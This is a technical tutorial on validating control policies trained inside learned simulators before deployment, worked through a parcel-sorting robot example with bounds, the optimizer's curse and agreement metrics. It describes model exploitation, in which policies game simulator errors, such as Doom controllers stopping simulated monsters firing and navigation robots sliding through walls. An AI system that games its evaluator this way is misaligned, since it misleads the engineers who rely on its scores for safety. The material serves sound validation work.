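# How to validate policies optimised inside learned simulators before relying on them for safety

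## What a learned simulator is, and why a high score inside one proves little

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a model that predicts how a real system will respond to an action. Engineers build an ordinary simulator by writing down the physics of a machine or the rules of a program, but they build a learned one by training a neural network on many recordings of the real system until it predicts what came next. A robot controller or a software agent can then practise in the simulator, which takes only computing time and doesn't risk breaking anything. This practice produces a score. Anyone deciding whether to use the controller or agent needs to know how well that score predicts its behaviour in the real system, including accidents.

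### Policies, returns and the training loop

Take a robot arm that sorts parcels in a depot, lifting each one off a conveyor belt and putting it into one of several bins. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, has a standard vocabulary for such a job. The state is everything about the arm, the belt and the parcels that bears on what happens next. The cameras and sensors capture only part of it, and what they capture is the observation. An action is a command to the motors. A policy is the rule that maps what the arm has observed to its next action, and a rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state, here one parcel from belt to bin. Each step may earn a reward, and the return is the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards discounted. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*,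 write the expected return of a policy π as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed from t = 0 to H.

Here r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, γ is the discount factor, H is the horizon (the number of steps) and E is the average over rollouts. That average depends on the starting states, the policy's choices and the system's dynamics (the probability of each next state given the current state and action). If a correctly sorted parcel earns 1, anything else earns 0 and there is no discounting (γ = 1), J is the success rate.

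A learned simulator puts an estimate in place of the true dynamics, and often a second model estimates the reward. Write Ĵ(π) for the average return under those estimates. Training then goes as follows:

1. A behaviour policy runs the real system while a logger records observations, actions and outcomes. It may be an existing controller, a human operator or a generator of random commands.
2. Engineers fit the simulator to the log, so that it predicts the next observation from the history and an action.
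3. The policy acts in the simulator, receives a predicted observation, and acts on that. After many such rollouts the training algorithm adjusts the policy in the direction that raises Ĵ.
4. The engineers install the optimised policy on the real system.

Suppose the depot's engineers have finished the third step, and the optimised policy succeeds in 97% of simulated episodes. If they ran 10,000 episodes, the sampling error is about a third of a percentage point either way. This is the error in estimating Ĵ, the success rate in the simulator. Running another million simulated episodes would reduce it but leave J, the success rate on the real belt, as uncertain as before.

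### Open-loop prediction and closed-loop rollout

Engineers usually check a new simulator by open-loop prediction. They feed it a real recorded history, compare the next observation it predicts with the recorded one, and return to the recording for the following step. Every prediction starts from recorded data, so errors don't build up.

Policy training needs closed-loop rollout, in which each output of the simulator becomes part of its next input, so an error at the first step carries into the second. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) points out that predicted and real trajectories can diverge quickly after a contact event even when the one-step error is small. For the parcel arm, a two-millimetre error in the gripper's position hardly matters in mid-air, but during a grasp it can determine whether the fingers close on the box or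 beside it.

Good open-loop scores are therefore weak evidence that a simulator is suitable for training a policy. A position paper, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), sorts evaluation targets into levels from L0 to L7 and observes that a video model can score highly up to L3 and still be weak at L6, where a fixed policy acts inside it. L7, the top level, concerns policies optimised against the model. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) similarly notes, at the bottom of its own scale, that a generated world can look plausible without responding correctly to the policy's actions, and that even a world that does respond to them may not respond as the real one would.

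### How training finds the simulator's errors

The simulator is most accurate for states and actions that are common in the log. Suppose the behaviour policy at the depot nearly always approached parcels slowly and from above. The network was then trained on thousands of slow vertical grasps and hardly any fast sideways ones. To do better than the logged behaviour, the optimised policy has to act differently, which leads it to different states. The difference between the states and actions in the training data and those the optimised policy reaches is called distribution shift.

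Distribution shift can compound as a policy acts. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result on imitation learning, where a policy copies correct actions from a log. If the policy errs at a rate ε on states like those in the log, the best possible bound on its mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If it can also train on the states its own actions lead to, the bound grows only as Hε. The extra factor of H appears because one mistake can carry the policy into unfamiliar states, where ε no longer describes its error rate and it makes further mistakes.

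Optimisation makes matters worse because it favours actions whose outcomes the simulator overestimates. For some fast sideways grasps, the network wrongly predicts that the parcel stays in the gripper. A few training rollouts include these grasps by chance and collect the reward. The algorithm then makes those actions more likely, so more rollouts include them, and after enough updates the policy may depend on the error. The network also wrongly predicts that some sound grasps will fail, but training steers the policy away from them, so these pessimistic errors do not offset the optimistic ones. This is called model exploitation, in which the policy gains simulated return from the simulator's errors with no matching gain in reality.

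Selection alone can make a simulated score much too high. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies all sort 80% of real parcels correctly, and the simulator's errors in scoring them are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best simulated score will be about 96%, even though the simulator has no overall bias and the winning policy is no better than the rest. This figure is only an illustration, because successive policies in a real training run are not independent draws, but gradient-based training also searches for high scores far more directly than picking the best of a thousand does.

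The exploitability gap puts a number on the result. It is simulated return minus real return for a policy optimised against that simulator. Call the error on any policy e(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π), let π₁ be the policy with the highest simulated return and π* the one with the highest real return. Since Ĵ(π₁) is at least Ĵ(π*), it follows that

e(π₁) − e(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π₁) ≥ 0.

The simulator overrates the policy that training selected by more than it overrates the policy that is really best, and the difference is at least the real return lost by choosing the wrong one. This bound is slightly looser in practice because training finds only an approximate maximum. The sim-to-real gap is a broader term than the exploitability gap, covering the difference between simulated and real outcomes for any given policy. A team can measure a small sim-to-real gap on its old controllers and still face a large exploitability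 gap on the new one, because nobody optimised the old controllers against this simulator's mistakes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a proof that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large.

### The Doom experiment

The best-known demonstration is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which uses a scenario from the video game Doom where the player must dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random, trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and trained a second to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to tune a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this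 simulated game.

In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber attributed this partly to the controller's access to the simulator's hidden state, the internal memory from which the network computes each next frame. To counter it, they adjusted the temperature, which sets how random each predicted frame is. They also compared survival in the simulator with average survival over 100 real games. The last column shows simulated survival minus real survival.

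| Temperature | Simulated score | Real score | Exploitability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

At temperature 0.10 the simulator was almost deterministic and its monsters never fired, so nearly any controller could score close to the maximum. The controller trained there did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. At 1.15 the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game. Simulated scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so nobody could have picked 1.15 without playing real games. The controller trained at 1.30 survived for less time on average than the one trained at 1.15, but far more consistently, and a safety reviewer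 might well prefer it.

### What has changed since 2018

Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating the loop for harder tasks, collecting new real data with each improved policy. This is now common practice, and researchers have added other precautions. Ibarz and colleagues recommend broad training data, shorter planning horizons and frequent replanning. Levine and colleagues describe starting short simulated rollouts from recorded real states and subtracting an estimate of the simulator's error from the reward. These measures reduce exploitation, but each depends on an estimate or a setting that can be wrong.

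The simulators have also grown from a few million parameters to hundreds of millions or more, and many now generate video. However, *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that video simulators still follow actions imprecisely, particularly in failures that come close to success, such as a grasp that almost holds. To correct this, it fine-tunes the simulator on rollouts from each improved policy. *VLAW* (2026) also improves the policy and simulator together, but was evaluated on only five task categories. Training on these rollouts improves the simulator, but the same rollouts can then no longer serve as an independent test of it.

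Robotics is one of the two main current uses of learned simulators. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter robot policy, which turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, inside a video simulator. A separate vision-language model watched each generated video and judged whether the task had succeeded. In 50 trials per task on a real arm, success at putting a toy eggplant into a sink rose from 4% to 72%, and at opening a drawer from 40% to 58%. Success at closing the drawer stayed at 62%. These results show that the method can produce large real gains. Success inside the simulator rose from 58% to 74%, but on a different set of tasks, so the two sets of results cannot be used to calculate an exploitability gap.

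Before running the trained policy on the robot, Sharma and colleagues evaluated it in the same kind of simulator it was trained in, partly to "ensure policy is safe for testing". A policy that has learned to exploit that simulator would pass this check because of the exploit. They warn that policies may exploit hallucinated physics, and they call for rigorous safety verification before any safety-critical use.

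The other use is in software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained language models on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict what a terminal, a search engine or a phone app would return after each command. Agents, language models that carry out tasks by issuing such commands, then practised against the predictions. On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark that runs agents on real software, plain training in the simulator lowered the success rate from 32.4% to 31.5%. Training raised it to 36.1% when the team gave the simulator detailed instructions about the hidden state of each environment and the errors to inject.

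The team raised the worry that such gains might come from exploiting simulator artefacts, and argued that testing in real environments on separate tasks eliminates it. That claims too much, because the tests show only that useful learning outweighed any exploitation. The policy may still have exploits, and a success rate is little evidence of whether it did damage along the way, such as a deletion that had no consequences in the simulated terminal. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) go further and train agents on simulated feedback without implementing the real environment. That saves a great deal of engineering, but anyone who wants to measure J must still build or find a real environment.

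### The claim that the depot has to support

The depot's engineers need a claim that specifies a policy, a task range, a horizon and a tolerated rate of harm, because "the policy is safe" is too vague to test. For the parcel arm, the claim might be that this version of the policy, handling boxes and padded bags of up to 10 kg at normal belt speed, damages a parcel or the arm in no more than 1 in 1,000 episodes of at most 30 seconds each. Contact with a person would need a separate, much stricter limit.

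Each part limits what the evidence can cover. Retraining produces a different policy, and evidence about the old one may not apply to it. A week of unusually heavy parcels falls outside the task range. Interpreting a per-episode rate also requires knowing the workload. At 2,000 parcels a shift, the tolerated rate allows an average of two damaging episodes per shift.

Even if the 97% success rate is exactly right, it does not show whether this claim is true. It implies 30 failures per 1,000 episodes, while the claim allows only one damaging episode per 1,000, and an episode can cause damage even when the parcel ends up in the correct bin. The engineers could also count damage in the simulator, but the behaviour policy seldom crushed a parcel or struck the frame, so the simulator's predictions of damage are based on few logged examples.

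## How far simulator accuracy can vouch for a policy

One response to model exploitation is to build a more accurate simulator. Reinforcement learning theory shows that if the simulator's predictions are close enough to reality, any policy, even one trained to score well in the simulator, will earn nearly the same return there as on the real belt. The theory also gives the accuracy required, which is very high for long tasks and must hold even for states and actions about which the engineers have no data.

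### One-step error and the horizon

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds the difference between a policy's simulated and real returns, given the simulator's worst one-step error and the length of the task.

Total variation distance measures the one-step error as the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of outcomes. If a certain lift drops the parcel 5% of the time in reality and 2% of the time in the simulator, and the only other outcome is not dropping it, the distance is 0.03. The largest such distance over all states and actions is δ. The effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter when later rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step. It is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible return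 is h.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the classic version. When the simulator's rewards are exact, it becomes, in this notation,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ δh(h − 1), for every policy π.

The bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon because the simulator can make an error at about h steps, and each error can change the reward on up to h later steps. Errors in the reward model matter less, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, because a wrong reward at one step doesn't alter the steps after it. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 at a horizon of 10. At a horizon of 100, it is 99 out of a possible 100, which gives the engineers almost no information.

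Part of the trouble is that the classic proof counts the same mistake repeatedly. It lets the simulator misplace a further δ of probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the simulated and real distributions over states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. This leads to a smaller bound:

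|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

At a horizon of 100 and δ = 0.01, the limit falls from 99 to about 50. Nobody can tighten it without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches it exactly. In that case, the real system stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, while the simulated one moves with probability δ at each step to a state with no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress requires changing the simulator's training objective, and proposes training it against the worst case instead of for average accuracy.

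The overlap argument also applies to the depot's claim about damage. If the arm receives ten commands a second, a 30-second episode has 300 steps, so the probability of damage in an episode can differ between simulator and reality by as much as 1 − (1 − δ)³⁰⁰. To keep that difference below 1 in 1,000, δ must be no more than about three in a million. Even then, the bound would support the claim only if the simulated damage rate were zero.

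### When the simulator prefers the worse policy

A simulator could be wrong about every return and still lead engineers to the right policy, provided it ranked policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation in terms of rankings. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

Suppose a cautious grasping policy sorts 80% of real parcels and a fast one sorts 75%, while the simulator gives them 78% and 85%. Optimising in that simulator will favour the fast policy, even though it performs worse on real parcels. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends that engineers judge a learned environment partly by whether it preserves policy rankings.

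The paper's main theorem is that such a pair exists whenever three conditions hold. The return must vary between policies, both in reality and in the simulator. The real and simulated returns must not rank all policies identically. The set of available policies must also contain an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. Gradient training of a large network searches through small changes of roughly this kind. A small network can't adjust its behaviour in each state independently, so the theorem applies to it less directly.

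The proof considers small changes to a policy. At any policy, there is a direction of change that raises the real return fastest and one that raises the simulated return fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises the simulated return while lowering the real one. The policies before and after that change form a reversed pair, which makes the simulator exploitable. If the directions coincide throughout an open region, the two rankings agree there. The return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere, so the simulator must then rank all policies correctly.

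The reversals also occur among policies that people might deploy. The theorem covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic ones. It does not apply to a choice from a finite list of policies, but the paper found no simple conditions that guarantee safety there either. Skalse and colleagues (2022) had shown that, for almost any finite list, an imperfect reward function need not reverse any ranking, whereas the corresponding guarantee fails for simulators.

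The theorem is weaker than its title suggests in two respects. It shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it. It also counts reversals of any size, so a simulator that reverses the ranking of two policies with real success rates of 80.00% and 80.01% is exploitable. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

### The safe horizon

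To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, the paper introduces a tolerance ε. A simulator is ε-exploitable if there are two policies for which reality prefers one by more than ε and the simulator prefers the other by more than ε. For that to happen, the simulator must misjudge at least one of the two returns by more than ε. Lobel and Parr's bound limits how large such an error can be, so keeping the bound at or below ε rules out every reversal of that size. Solving for the horizon gives the safe horizon:

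H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

If the effective horizon h is at most H, no policy can score more than ε higher than another in the simulator and more than ε lower than it in the real environment. The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

Suppose the engineers will tolerate a reversal worth 10% of the maximum return. At an effective horizon of 10, the maximum return is 10, so ε = 1. The formula gives a safe horizon of exactly 10 when δ = 1/81, or about 0.012. The simulator's probability for any next outcome, in any state and after any action, must therefore be within 1.2 percentage points of the true probability. At an effective horizon of 100, the same tolerance gives ε = 10, and the largest permissible δ is about 0.0011, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point. In general, a 10% tolerance requires δ to be no more than 1/(9(h − 1)), so a tenfold increase in the horizon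 requires roughly a tenfold reduction in the worst error.

The formula is exact for the worst-case system, and most systems tolerate more error than it permits. The paper compares pairs of transition models in a toy problem with three states and a maximum return of 10. One pair had δ = 0.81, and its largest reversal was 0.66, although the formula allowed for 8.79. Another had a smaller δ of 0.64 but a larger reversal of 4.35. A third pair, with δ = 0.14, ranked the policies identically, although the formula allowed for a reversal of 5.58. A simulator that exceeds the permitted error may therefore still be usable, and δ alone is a poor guide to which of two simulators is more dangerous.

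### Why test data cannot supply the number

To use the safe horizon as a certificate, the engineers would have to know δ, the maximum error over every state and action. A test set gives only the average error over the recorded states and actions. An average of 0.001 would not show that δ is within the 0.0011 that a horizon of 100 requires, because a simulator that was exactly right on 999 transitions in every 1,000 and completely wrong on the other would have the same average. If the optimised policy makes that transition in every episode, every simulated episode is misleading.

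Other versions of the lemma replace the maximum with an average. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves that the error in return is at most 2h(h − 1) times the simulator's one-step error, averaged over the states and actions that the evaluated policy visits inside the simulator. At a horizon of 10, an average error of 0.001 would limit the error in return to 0.18 out of 10. But to measure that average, the depot's engineers would have to put the real arm into those states, repeat the same actions many times and compare the outcomes. They have no reliable way of recreating a parcel halfway out of a moving gripper, and some simulated states may be physically impossible.

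*Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) likewise requires accuracy only for the policy under evaluation, which helps when engineers know that policy in advance. But their existing data come from the behaviour policy. The 2022 survey gives a version of the lemma for this case, which uses the average error on the logged data plus a term that grows as training moves the new policy away from the behaviour policy.

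*AnyGoal* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the behaviour policy always takes the same action in a given state. The log then contains only one action per state, so a network can ignore the action and still have zero error, even on held-out recordings from the same policy. The network would also predict the same result for a gentle grasp and a violent one, so an optimiser would not favour the gentle one. *AnyGoal* recommends testing familiar actions in familiar conditions, but in combinations the behaviour policy never produced. This catches simulators that have only memorised the behaviour policy's patterns, though no finite set of combinations can establish a simulator's maximum error.

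Total variation can also penalise small errors heavily in physical systems. The exploitability theorems cover Markov decision processes (models defined by states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards) with finitely many states and actions, and extending them to continuous and partly observed systems is left to future work. A robot arm's position is continuous. If the real gripper always ends up at one point and the simulator always predicts a point a tenth of a millimetre away, the real and predicted outcomes never coincide, so the distance between their distributions is 1, the maximum. An excellent simulator could therefore have the worst possible δ. Including random noise in both distributions would reduce the distance, but the result would then depend heavily on how much noise the engineers assume.

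A simulator can rank policies correctly without showing that any of them is safe. It could report half the true damage rate for every policy and still put them in the right order. If the return counts only sorted parcels, the theorem does not limit the simulator's errors about damage. The bounds are most useful for planning. They explain why engineers should prefer short simulated rollouts, and why a simulator that was adequate for one-second grasps may be unsuitable for a policy that plans a whole episode.

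### Picking the best score

The example of 1,000 equally good policies showed that selection alone can inflate a simulated score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this problem in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The chosen project is usually worth less than estimated, because a project is more likely to come first when its estimate is too high.

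Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option's average overestimate is never negative, and is positive whenever noise can change the choice. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler found that when all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten. Ben-Haim's formula for the average of the largest of n estimates gives about 1.87 for twenty.

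Suppose the depot has 20 candidate policies, each of which really sorts 80% of parcels. The engineers score each one on 64 simulated episodes. Even in a perfect simulator, chance variation in which parcels appear gives each score a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best of the 20 will score about 89% on average, nine points too high, and will look clearly better than the other 19.

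Overestimation is worst when the policies are equally good, because real differences make the best one easier to pick. Those differences help less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction fixes an error in their simulation of three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time but overestimates the chosen option's value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 first reported. At the depot, with five points of noise and real gaps of five points, the winner's score would still be nearly three points too high on average.

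Correlated errors also change the result. If the simulator makes every parcel slightly too easy to grip, all the scores rise together, and selecting the highest adds less to the winner's score. Comparing the candidates can't reveal this shared bias.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters found the same effect in simulator training. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, study domain randomisation, in which engineers train a policy on many versions of a simulator with different masses, friction coefficients and delays. Let J(θ) be the average return of a policy with parameters θ over all possible versions, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the n versions drawn for training. They define the simulation optimisation bias as

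b = E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ) ≥ 0,

where each maximum is over θ and E averages over the draws. The policy that does best on n particular versions owes some of its score to their peculiarities. The bias shrinks as n grows. In a toy problem, an operator sets a catapult to throw as low as possible without knowing whether it stands on Mars or Venus. After tuning on 30 random draws, the throw was still about 0.9 metres higher than predicted.

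Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand. If the engineers knew that real success rates varied between candidates by about five points, as much as the noise, they would halve the winner's estimated lead over the average. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the distributions this adjustment needs. When a policy has been optimised against a learned simulator, the engineers don't know the typical size of the simulator's error.

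### Rescoring on fresh simulated episodes

A simpler precaution is to rescore the selected policy on simulated episodes that played no part in training or selection. If the nine extra points came from 64 lucky episodes, the score will fall back to about 80% over 10,000 new episodes. This check takes little compute, so there is little excuse for omitting it. But the new episodes come from the same simulator, so any exploit the policy has learned will work in them too.

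Muratore and colleagues' SPOTA algorithm builds a more thorough version into training. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulator versions, then draws new sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. It then tests the candidate against each reference on that reference's set, using the same starting states and sensor noise for both, and records how far the candidate falls short of the reference. Training stops if an upper confidence limit on the average shortfall is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, SPOTA repeats the process with more simulator versions.

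The SPOTA experiments tested policies on two real machines, one balancing a ball on a plate and the other keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Policies trained on a single version of the simulator had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two ball trials and in every pole trial. Most policies trained on varied versions of the simulator (domain randomisation) worked. This is good evidence for domain randomisation, but SPOTA's statistical guarantee covers only new simulator versions drawn from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply if reality lies outside that distribution.

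Learned simulators make this even harder. Muratore and colleagues could vary friction because an engineer had written a friction coefficient into the program, but a neural network fitted to video has no such setting. The follow-up method in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses returns from the real machine to adjust the range of simulator versions, so those returns can no longer serve as test data.

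### Scoring in a second simulator

The engineers can also train a second simulator on separate data and score the chosen policy there. The policy was not trained in this simulator, so exploits that depend on errors unique to the first simulator should stop working. The remaining overestimate depends on the correlation between the two simulators' errors. If those errors are normally distributed with mean zero and equal spread, and their correlation is ρ, the policy's average overestimate in the second simulator is ρ times its overestimate in the first.

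The table applies this to the 20 equally good candidates, each with a real success rate of 80%. The five points of noise come from a different source in each row.

| Source of the noise | Score at selection | Fresh episodes, same simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in the 64 episodes | 89% | 80% | 80% |
| Errors found only in the first simulator | 89% | 89% | 80% |
| Errors half shared (ρ = 0.5) | 89% | 89% | 85% |
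| Errors fully shared (ρ = 1) | 89% | 89% | 89% |

In the half-shared case, the engineers would see the score fall from 89% to 85% and could easily conclude that they had removed all the inflation, when half of it remained.

If the engineers split the depot's log at random, the two simulators are likely to share errors. Neither half contains more than a few fast sideways grasps, so both simulators have to extrapolate to predict the outcomes, and two simulators of the same design may extrapolate in similar ways. Starting both from the same pretrained video model, or using the same model to judge success, creates further shared errors. Splitting the log also leaves each simulator with less training data, so both may be less accurate.

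Data from a different behaviour policy are more useful than another random sample. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared two simulators trained on the same 200 expert demonstrations but different sets of 1,000 further robot episodes. One set came from an early version of a policy, which tried a wider range of actions, and the other came from the final, narrower version. The simulator trained on the wider data predicted held-out episodes more accurately at every horizon on both tasks. The experiment did not test whether either simulator could expose an exploit.

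Simulators of different kinds provide a more independent check than simulators that differ only in their data. *RankCert* (2026) applies this approach to AI tutors, using five families of simulated student with different assumptions about how people learn. Its decision rules select one of eight tutoring policies, or none, without using results from one held-out family, which is then used to score the decision. All five families may still omit something that matters to real students, such as boredom.

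In robotics, *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trains policies inside seven learned simulators and scores them in RoboTwin 2.0, a separate robot simulator. Every configuration improved on the starting policy, though none matched training directly in RoboTwin. Each score is the best reached at any point in the training budget, which suits a benchmark meant to find the best result each simulator can produce. Using these scores for validation would bring back the optimizer's curse, because choosing the best checkpoint by its RoboTwin score makes RoboTwin part of the selection.

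The benchmark also includes a small real-robot comparison on a bottle-lifting task. Policies trained in two of the learned simulators completed 25% and 30% of the task's stages, compared with 10% for the starting policy. On a different bottle task in RoboTwin, policies from the same two simulators succeeded 67% and 71% of the time. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but the real results show that a good score in a separate simulator is weak evidence of a policy's absolute performance on a real robot.

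At the depot, a sharp fall in the policy's score in the second simulator would be a good reason to reject the policy or investigate it, since at least one of the two simulators must be wrong. Matching scores of 97% would give some reassurance about fast sideways grasps only if at least one of the two logs contained a reasonable number of such grasps.

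## Measuring the gap between simulated and real results

A second simulator can give engineers reason to doubt a score, but only real rollouts show how far the score is from the truth. Engineers run the same policies in the simulator and on the real system, then compare the results. The depot's old controllers are convenient anchor policies, meaning fixed policies of known, different strength that were not trained in the simulator. What engineers can conclude about the optimised policy depends on how they measure agreement and which policies they include.

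### Five measures of agreement

Take n policies, and write Jᵢ for the real success rate of policy i and Ĵᵢ for its simulated one. The simplest measure is the mean value error, the average size of the gap:

MVE = (1/n) Σᵢ |Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ|.

The average of |Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ| is easy to interpret because it is in percentage points of success. It doesn't show the direction of the error, so a team should also report the average of Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ, which is positive when the simulator overestimates success on average.

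Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. With m̂ and m as the average simulated and real success rates, it is

r = Σᵢ (Ĵᵢ − m̂)(Jᵢ − m) / √[ Σᵢ (Ĵᵢ − m̂)² × Σᵢ (Jᵢ − m)² ].

It runs from −1 to 1. Adding 20 points to every simulated score, or halving them all, leaves it unchanged.

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. If no two policies tie, and dᵢ is the difference between policy i's simulated and real rank, it reduces to

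ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of all pairs of policies that the simulator puts in the right order:

A = (pairs in the same order in both lists) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Some papers report Kendall's τ, which equals 2A − 1 when there are no ties.

Reversing two nearly equal policies does little harm, while reversing a good one and a bad one could be serious. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which the robotics benchmark SIMPLER introduced in 2024, takes this into account. For each policy, it finds the reversed pair with the largest real difference, and then averages over the policies:

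MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Jᵢ − Jⱼ| × 1[the two lists order i and j differently].

The last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An MMRV of 0 means there are no reversals, and an MMRV of 0.10 means that each policy's worst reversal, averaged across policies, spans ten percentage points of real success.

Other papers define MMRV by the difference in real rank instead of the difference in real success rate. Under that definition, swapping first and third place counts as 2, whether the policies' real success rates are one percentage point apart or forty. Values from the two versions aren't comparable, since the success-rate version cannot exceed 1 and the rank version can reach n − 1 for n policies.

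### An example with six policies

Suppose the depot has five anchor policies and one optimised policy, and the engineers have run enough episodes to ignore sampling error.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Anchor 2 | 35% | 45% | 10 |
| Anchor 3 | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| Anchor 4 | 65% | 75% | 10 |
| Anchor 5 | 80% | 90% | 10 |
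| Optimised policy | 55% | 97% | 42 |

The simulator looks excellent on the anchors alone. It ranks them perfectly and overestimates each by ten points. Adding the optimised policy changes the measures as follows.

| Measure | Five anchors | All six policies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value error | 10 points | 15.3 points |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Pairwise ranking accuracy | 100% | 87% |
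| MMRV, by success rate | 0 | 0.10 |
| MMRV, by rank | 0 | 0.83 |

The simulator overestimates the success rate of the one policy the engineers want to deploy by 42 points, even though a correlation of 0.87 and an MMRV of 0.10 would look respectable in a published evaluation. It ranks that policy first when it is really third, and replacing the best anchor with it would cut real success from 80% to 55%. Subtracting the anchors' ten-point offset would lower the prediction to 87%, which is still 32 points too high.

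The measures also depend heavily on the choice of anchors. If the engineers had four anchors at each level instead of one, the correlation over all 21 policies would rise to 0.95 and the MMRV would fall to 0.08, even though the simulator would overrate the optimised policy by just as much. If they instead dropped the two weakest anchors, which are too poor to deploy, the correlation over the remaining four policies would fall to 0.44. A high correlation is easy to get when the policies vary widely in quality, because almost any simulator will rank a competent controller above a very poor one.

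All five measures average over policies, but the engineers intend to rely on a single policy that training selected for its high simulated score. They should therefore report that policy's exploitability gap separately, next to the range of gaps on the anchors. Here the anchors' gaps are all 10 and the optimised policy's is 42, a difference the averages obscure. It would also help to test on the real belt several versions of the policy saved at different stages of simulator training. If the gap widens as the simulated score climbs, the later gains probably come from model exploitation.

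### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues (2020) give an early real example of this problem in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They used Habitat, an ordinary simulator that moves a virtual robot through 3D scans of buildings according to programmed rules. They scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy of it, and tested nine navigation policies in both places on reaching a given point. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

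The main cause was an exploit that policies had learned while training in Habitat. When a virtual robot hit a wall, it slid along the surface instead of stopping, and the policies used this to take shortcuts through spaces that a real robot can't get through. After the team switched off the sliding and tuned other simulator settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. They tuned the settings on the same nine policies, so the correlation might well be lower for new ones.

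These policies were optimised in the same simulator that evaluated them, whereas much of the recent evidence for learned simulators comes from policies that were not.

### Eight checkpoints in a Veo simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), compares a learned simulator with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator is the video generator Veo 2, fine-tuned on robot recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and a sequence of planned arm poses. It generates four camera views together, including one from each wrist.

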